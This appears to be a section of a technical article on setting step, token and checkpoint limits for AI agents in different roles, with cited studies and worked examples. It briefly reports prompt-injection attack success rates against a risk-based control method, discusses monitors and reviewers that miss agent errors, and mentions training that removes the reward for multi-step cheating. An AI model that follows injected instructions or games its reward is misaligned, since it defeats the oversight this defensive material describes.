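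Pan and colleagues tested the method against prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions for the agent. The average success rate of the attacks fell from 77% to 45% when the instructions were in the user's request, and from 49% to 30% when they were in the results of tool calls. The agents did about as well as before on ordinary tasks. Larger risk budgets made them more useful but less safe. The attacks that still succeeded show that the method depends on how well the software recognises risk. The software could easily give a low risk score to deleting a table called "old_addresses", even if the shop had no other copy. The tests also covered only deliberate attacks, not the ordinary mistakes an agent makes in a long run.

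Limits can also create risks. A hard stop could leave the shop with half of its customer addresses in a new table and the other half in the old one. Warnings could lead an agent to skip a necessary check. Those in the video system include instructions to stop repeating checks and to settle conflicting evidence by majority vote, which is reasonable for answering a question about a video but not for deleting files. A token limit can also leave a monitor with less reasoning to read. The harness could avoid leaving work half done by letting the agent finish or undo a group of related changes before it stops, and by preventing it from starting a new group when too few steps or tokens remain.

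## Setting limits for different agent roles

No published study derives limits on steps, tokens or planning for a full set of agent roles. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks and still consider it an open question whether any general theory can predict how reliable agents are over long runs. The advice on each role is therefore inferred from measurements that researchers made for other purposes, except where a named study tested the limit directly.

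### What frameworks and products do now

Several frameworks link an agent's role to how much freedom it should have, but they don't translate this into a number of steps. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels by what the user does, from operating the agent to observing it. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe a scheme for the oil company ExxonMobil. They rate an agent's ability on a scale from simple tool through adviser, junior operator and senior operator to plant manager. The rating sets the maximum autonomy the agent could have, and the company then chooses a level based on the risk, whether people can undo the agent's actions, and who is accountable. For example, a coding agent's changes to a code repository count as reversible, while commands to a chemical plant do not.

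*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) sets a maximum level of autonomy for each class of action instead of for the whole agent. Under this scheme, the web shop's agent could read orders freely but would need approval to issue a refund.

Limits in actual software differ widely, and the reasons are mostly technical.

| Software | Limit on a run |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK, late 2025 | 10 turns by default |
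| LangGraph | 25 "supersteps" by default |
| nanobot | 30 iterations |
| Hermes | 50 iterations |
| ZeroClaw | Recursion limit of 100 |
| Agent-Zero | 1,200 seconds, with no step limit listed |
| OpenCode | No built-in limit on steps or cost |

The first figure comes from a copy of OpenAI's documentation hosted by Tessl. The limits for the middle four agents come from *PAST-Bench* (2026), and the last comes from *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026). The units differ too. According to a reply in nirgi's *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, LangGraph counts supersteps, which are rounds of its internal loop. A model call and the tool call that follows it usually take one superstep each, so a limit of 25 allows only about 12 tool calls. LangChain, which develops LangGraph, won't accept a limit below 25 for its coding agent because that would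 break valid runs, and an example in its documentation raises the limit to 1,000.

In practice, most runs end early. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

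As people gain experience, they also require approval less often but interrupt more. New users let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Between those two levels of experience, interruptions rise from 5% to about 9% of the agent's stretches of work. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. The data can't rule out that some users simply grew tired of approving actions.

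Users interrupted Claude to supply missing context or a correction in 32% of cases, and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. A step limit could help only in the second group of cases.

### Measure first, then set the limit

The shop's owner should first decide which failures matter and how many she can accept. If a fix fails the tests, she pays for a rerun. If it passes but still shows wrong dates, customers see the mistake. Suppose she can accept the second kind of failure in 3% of tasks.

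She then runs the agent on past tasks of several lengths, a few times each. Different tasks tell her more than extra runs of the same one, because an agent tends to succeed or fail consistently on a given task. If the results of two runs on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, five runs of one task tell her about as much about the average success rate as 1.7 separate tasks. Her results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

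| Human time for the task | Correct | Passed the tests but wrong | Tool calls in successful runs (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 97% | 0.5% | 25 |
| 1 hour | 90% | 2% | 60 |
| 4 hours | 70% | 6% | 180 |
| 12 hours | 45% | 11% | 400 |

One-hour tasks meet her standard but four-hour tasks do not, so she should split the longer tasks or have someone review them. She would need about 100 different tasks to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3%, even if no wrong fix passed the tests. Her own results are still a safer guide than a published 50% time horizon.

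The cap on tool calls comes from the last column. Stopping one-hour tasks after 60 calls would lose at most one success in 20, so her 90% success rate would fall no lower than 85.5%.

Two studies of coding agents seem to disagree about how tight such a cap can be. Gao and Peng (2025), in *More with Less*, ran three models on 100 software issues without a limit, then capped them at the 75th percentile of those run lengths. Costs fell by 24% to 68%, and the models solved about as many issues as before. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, applied a cap at the same percentile to recorded runs. The share of solved issues fell by 8 to 16 percentage points if runs that reached the cap counted as failures, and by up to 4.3 points if the software submitted whatever fix existed by then.

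The most likely explanation is that Gao and Peng told the agent after every call how many turns it had left. The agents in the recordings didn't know about the cap, so they couldn't hurry. Gao and Peng also gave each agent up to three attempts to produce a fix, and the models differed, so the reminders may not explain the whole gap. But *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* reports a similar problem with a limit of 120 commands. Until the researchers displayed a running count, agents tended to use all 120 exploring and submit nothing. A cap should therefore be much higher if the agent can't see it.

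Gao and Peng started agents on a low limit and granted one extension on request if they hadn't finished. This cut costs by a further 12% to 24% compared with a fixed limit, with similar or better results.

Engineers need to choose a cap using runs that did not have a tight cap themselves. *TurnCost* (2026) analyses a collection of agent runs that excludes every run that reached the iteration limit, even those whose fix worked. An engineer who used such data would set the cap too low, then lower it again when the next batch of runs was shorter. The paper also finds that cost grew with the number of turns to the power of 1.23, because the model rereads the history on each turn. Twice as many turns therefore cost about 2.3 times as much.

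Limits have to be set again when the model changes. When Gao and Peng ran agents without a turn limit, Gemini 2.5 Pro took 44 turns or fewer on three-quarters of its runs, while Claude 4 Sonnet took more than 44 on about three-quarters of its own. A 44-turn cap chosen to suit Gemini would have cut off most of Claude's runs.

### How far apart to place checkpoints

A checkpoint adds the cost of a review but reduces how much work an error can spoil. Computer operators have long faced the same choice when deciding how often to save a program's progress in case of a crash. Young (1974), in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, found a simple rule for it. Suppose a review costs as much as *c* steps, a failure comes every *M* steps on average, and reviews are *k* steps apart. Reviews then add *c*/*k* to the cost of each step. A failure wastes half an interval on average,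 which adds about *k*/(2*M*). The total is lowest when the two are equal:

*k* = √(2*cM*)

If a review takes as long as 10 steps and a failure occurs every 500 steps, the best interval between reviews is √(2 × 10 × 500), or 100 steps. Young's example was an IBM mainframe that took 15 seconds to save its progress and failed about every 15 hours, which gave an interval of 21 minutes.

Young assumed that someone notices a failure as soon as it happens. That is reasonable for a crashed mainframe but not for an agent that has chosen the wrong time zone. If errors come to light only at the next review, the whole interval is wasted instead of half of it. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, worked out this case. With an error probability of *ε* per step, the cost for each step of finished work is

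(1 + *c*/*k*) × (1 − *ε*)⁻ᵏ

With the same numbers as before, this is lowest at 66 steps. The table gives the extra cost of reviews and repeated work, compared with an agent that makes no mistakes and needs no reviews.

| Steps between reviews | Extra cost if errors are noticed at once | Extra cost if only a review reveals them |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 43% | 47% |
| 50 | 25% | 33% |
| 66 | 22% | 31% |
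| 100 | 21% | 34% |
| 200 | 28% | 57% |
| 500 | 74% | 178% |

The exact interval hardly matters. Reviewing every 100 steps instead of every 66 raises the total cost by only about 2%. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports that in a real training run on 504 graphics processors, an interval 1.4 times the ideal added 0.1 percentage points to the cost. A rough estimate of the failure rate is therefore enough, unless it is off by a factor of ten.

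Zhao and colleagues tested their formula on GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 arithmetic steps, where the model made a mistake on about 5% of steps. They counted each review as equal to 1, 4 or 16 steps of work, and predicted that reviewing every 4, 8 and 16 steps, respectively, would take the least total work of the intervals they tried. All three predictions were right. The reviewer was a program that never made mistakes, so the experiment confirms the arithmetic for spacing reviews but doesn't show how well the formula works with a fallible reviewer.

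The costs of a step and a review have to be in the same unit, and money is the easiest. Suppose each step is a tool call costing 2 pence and a person's review costs £5, as much as 250 steps. The best interval between reviews is then 500 steps by Young's rule, or 250 if only reviews reveal errors. At 250 steps, about 40% of the intervals would contain an error. This can be acceptable when people's time is expensive and computing is cheap, provided that the work can be redone.

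*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a more detailed model for people supervising an agent, which includes the time to find the first error, correct it and redo the later steps. Under this model, people should check almost every step if step accuracy is 70% or lower, and only once at the end if it is 99%. In a study with 48 participants, checks at the recommended points reduced the time to finish a task by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. The agents were simulated, with errors planted in advance, so the model's estimate of their accuracy was better than it would be in practice.

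### When the rule's assumptions fail

The square-root rule assumes a constant hazard, but nobody knows whether an agent's hazard rises or falls during long tasks. If failures come every 1,000 steps in the first half of a job and every 250 in the second, the rule gives intervals of 141 steps for the first half and 71 for the second. If an agent mostly fails by misreading its instructions, the first review should come early. Young conceded that failures tend to cluster in practice because people wrongly believe they have fixed the cause. An agent that resumes after a superficial correction could easily fail again soon, so it makes sense to shorten the interval after a failed review.

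Evenly spaced checkpoints are a good default when nothing is known about where the risk lies. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) compared ways of placing three checkpoints in a 20-step process, where the checkpoints were used to identify the step that had caused a fault. The worst-case error was 0.41 with even spacing and between 0.69 and 0.77 when the checkpoints were bunched or placed at random. The experiment assumed that evidence of a fault fades at the same rate at every step.

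A second assumption is that reviews catch errors. Suppose a reviewer always misses one kind of error, which makes up a fifth of the total. A job of 3,000 steps would contain about six errors, and the chance that at least one survived every review would be about 70%. Reviewing more often wouldn't help with those errors, but adding a second reviewer that made different mistakes would. For example, suppose 5% of steps are wrong, and a checker accepts a fifth of wrong steps and rejects 5% of right ones. By the formula of Zhao and colleagues, one check reduces the share of wrong steps to 1.1%. A second check reduces it to 0.2% if it is independent of the first, which is rarely true when the same model does both.

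People also miss errors. In a preliminary study by Zhou and colleagues, participants failed to identify an existing error in five of 40 trials. In three of those five, they saw that the result was wrong but overlooked the original mistake because they expected the agent to correct itself.

The rule also treats every review as taking the same effort, although reading 200 steps takes longer than reading 20. Only the fixed part of that effort, such as getting to know the task, is a reason to space reviews further apart. If a review takes as much effort as five steps, plus a twentieth of a step for each step it covers, the total at an interval of 100 is still ten steps, but the best interval drops from 66 to about 46. Zhao and colleagues show that checking every step is best if all of the effort grows in proportion to length.

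Finally, the rule applies only when the agent can redo the work. When it can't, a review after the action comes too late, so the checkpoint should come immediately before the action.

### Which length to limit in each role

| Role | Limit tightly | Leave loose |
|---|---|---|
| Tool caller | Reasoning before each call | Number of calls |
| Search agent | Number of searches | Reasoning about the results |
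| Planner | Steps it commits to before seeing a result | Reasoning about the plan |
| Coding agent with tests | Steps between checkpoints, and work after the tests pass | Total steps |
| Agent whose actions nobody can undo | Each irreversible action | Reading and reasoning |
| Reviewer | Amount it reads at once | Reasoning about what it reads |

A tool caller handles short requests, such as looking up a parcel. Qi's small model chose functions best after a sentence or so of reasoning, so a low effort setting is a sensible starting point. The owner should still compare a few settings on a current model. The cap on calls is needed only to stop loops. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) gave agents 40 turns for a job that a reference solution did in six to eight. Claude took 3 to 9 turns and GPT-4.1 took 3 to 28, so the limit never stopped a run. The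 default of ten turns in OpenAI's software would have stopped at least one. For short jobs, a cap of about five times the expected number of calls seems reasonable.

A search agent only reads, so a failed run does no damage, but the agent can keep searching for a long time. Since Dong and colleagues saw little gain beyond ten tool calls per question, an owner could set an initial limit of five searches and allow one extension to ten. This approach comes from Gao and Peng's work on coding, and nobody seems to have tested it on search.

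A planner's mistakes affect everything that follows, while its reasoning adds little to the total length of a long job. A 20,000-token plan adds only 200 tokens per step to a 100-step run. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BAMAS*, make a similar judgement about how to spend money. When their system uses a planner, it gives that role to the most capable of the models it has selected. However, they tested complete systems and did not measure the benefit of a better planner separately.

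For a planner, the limit should apply to the planning horizon, the number of steps it commits to in advance, unless the task makes the necessary steps obvious from the start. An owner could find a suitable horizon by asking the planner to predict the results of its next ten calls and recording how many it gets right before the first serious mistake. If the predictions usually fail after the fourth call, the planner shouldn't commit to more than about four calls at a time. *State-Aware Runtime for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a conceptual proposal without measurements, recommends a stricter version in which the agent looks several steps ahead, carries out one, observes the result and plans again.

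A long-running coding agent can have a generous total limit, because tests show whether it is making progress and version control can restore earlier work, but its runs should still have checkpoints. *Forage V2* (2026) describes a system that divides work into rounds of, for example, 15 turns and runs an evaluator between rounds, so the limit on each round also determines when the work is checked. For the shop, a round could last about 66 calls and end by saving a copy of the code and running tests that the agent can't edit.

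The work an agent does after its own tests first pass should also be limited. Yang and colleagues found that, with one harness, Qwen3.6-27B ran 18 more commands on average after that point, then usually submitted the same fix it already had. Those commands accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs. Stopping once the same fix had passed twice saved 23% of the cost and solved one percentage point fewer issues, though the results don't rule out a true loss of more than two points.

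The rule doesn't suit every agent. With a second harness, the same model changed its fix after a pass in 40% of the runs that the rule would have stopped, compared with 10% with the first, and stopping early lowered its score by 2.8 points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's late changes broke more fixes than they repaired, so stopping it early improved the results. An owner doesn't need to know which fixes are correct to count how often they change after passing. If they rarely change, stopping early does little harm to the results.

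If an agent can take irreversible actions, such as sending refunds or emails to customers, the limit should be that a person or a strict rule must approve each one. In a sample of almost a million tool calls through Anthropic's programming interface, Claude judged 0.8% to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that made 1,000 calls would need only eight approvals, though an agent that answers customers' emails would need far more. OpenAI's *Running agents* describes how a run can continue after a reviewer rejects a call: the model receives a message, such as a request to propose a safer alternative.

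An agent that takes irreversible actions can read and reason freely, since longer reasoning usually gives a monitor more to examine. It should plan only one irreversible action at a time and check the outcome before planning the next. An owner who trains the agent herself also has reason to use a short training horizon like MONA's, which removes the reward for multi-step cheating.

The reviewer needs a limit on how much it reads at once. Models that search for errors have done much worse on long transcripts, but more reasoning made them more accurate, so the limit should apply to input rather than reasoning. The owner can find this limit by planting known mistakes in stretches of 25, 50, 100 and 200 steps and recording how many the reviewer finds. If the reviewer becomes unreliable beyond 50 steps, the worker's checkpoints should be no more than 50 steps apart, even if the square-root rule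 gives a longer interval. Checking every 50 steps raises the overhead only slightly, from 31% at the ideal interval to 33%. The reviewer also needs the original instructions and a summary of earlier decisions. Otherwise it can't detect that step 140 contradicts a decision the agent made at step 12.

### The case against fixed limits

A fixed limit goes out of date quickly. At the rate Faisal reports, the length of task that agents can finish grows about tenfold in a year. People would then give agents longer jobs, and a cap based on last year's runs would stop many of them. Limits can go out of date even without a new model. Anthropic found that Claude Code's longest stretches of work lengthened smoothly across model releases, which suggests that users' trust and ambitions were changing as well. Checkpoint intervals go out of date more slowly, because halving the error rate per step makes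 the ideal interval only about 1.4 times as long.

Stopping an agent after a set number of turns can also waste good work. In OpenAI's software, a run that exceeds its limit ends with an error unless the developer has written a routine that returns a final message instead. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a user reports being unable to retrieve the part of the work that the agent had apparently completed. Saving results outside the run at each checkpoint avoids this and lets developers reverse a half-finished change.

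Bernstein's *Explicit max_turns on task create* describes a tool that automatically calculates each agent's turn limit from the complexity of the task, the speed of the model and the time available. This should remain suitable for longer than a single fixed limit for all agents, but it requires judging complexity in advance, and models are poor at estimating how much of a budget they will need.

Anthropic argues against requiring a person to approve every action. It expects such rules to cause friction without necessarily making agents safer, and thinks the requirement should be that people can monitor an agent and intervene. Its data offer some support, since experienced users approve fewer actions but interrupt more often. Step-by-step approval also becomes impractical on bigger jobs. People were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. But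 Anthropic sells the agent it studied, and it acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before release. A person watching an agent handle insurance claims may not notice when to interrupt.

That is a reason to require approval for particular actions and to schedule reviews, both of which work even when nobody is watching. It doesn't justify removing the cap altogether, because an agent that keeps repeating a harmless failed action may never do anything that needs approval. A high cap would at least end the run.
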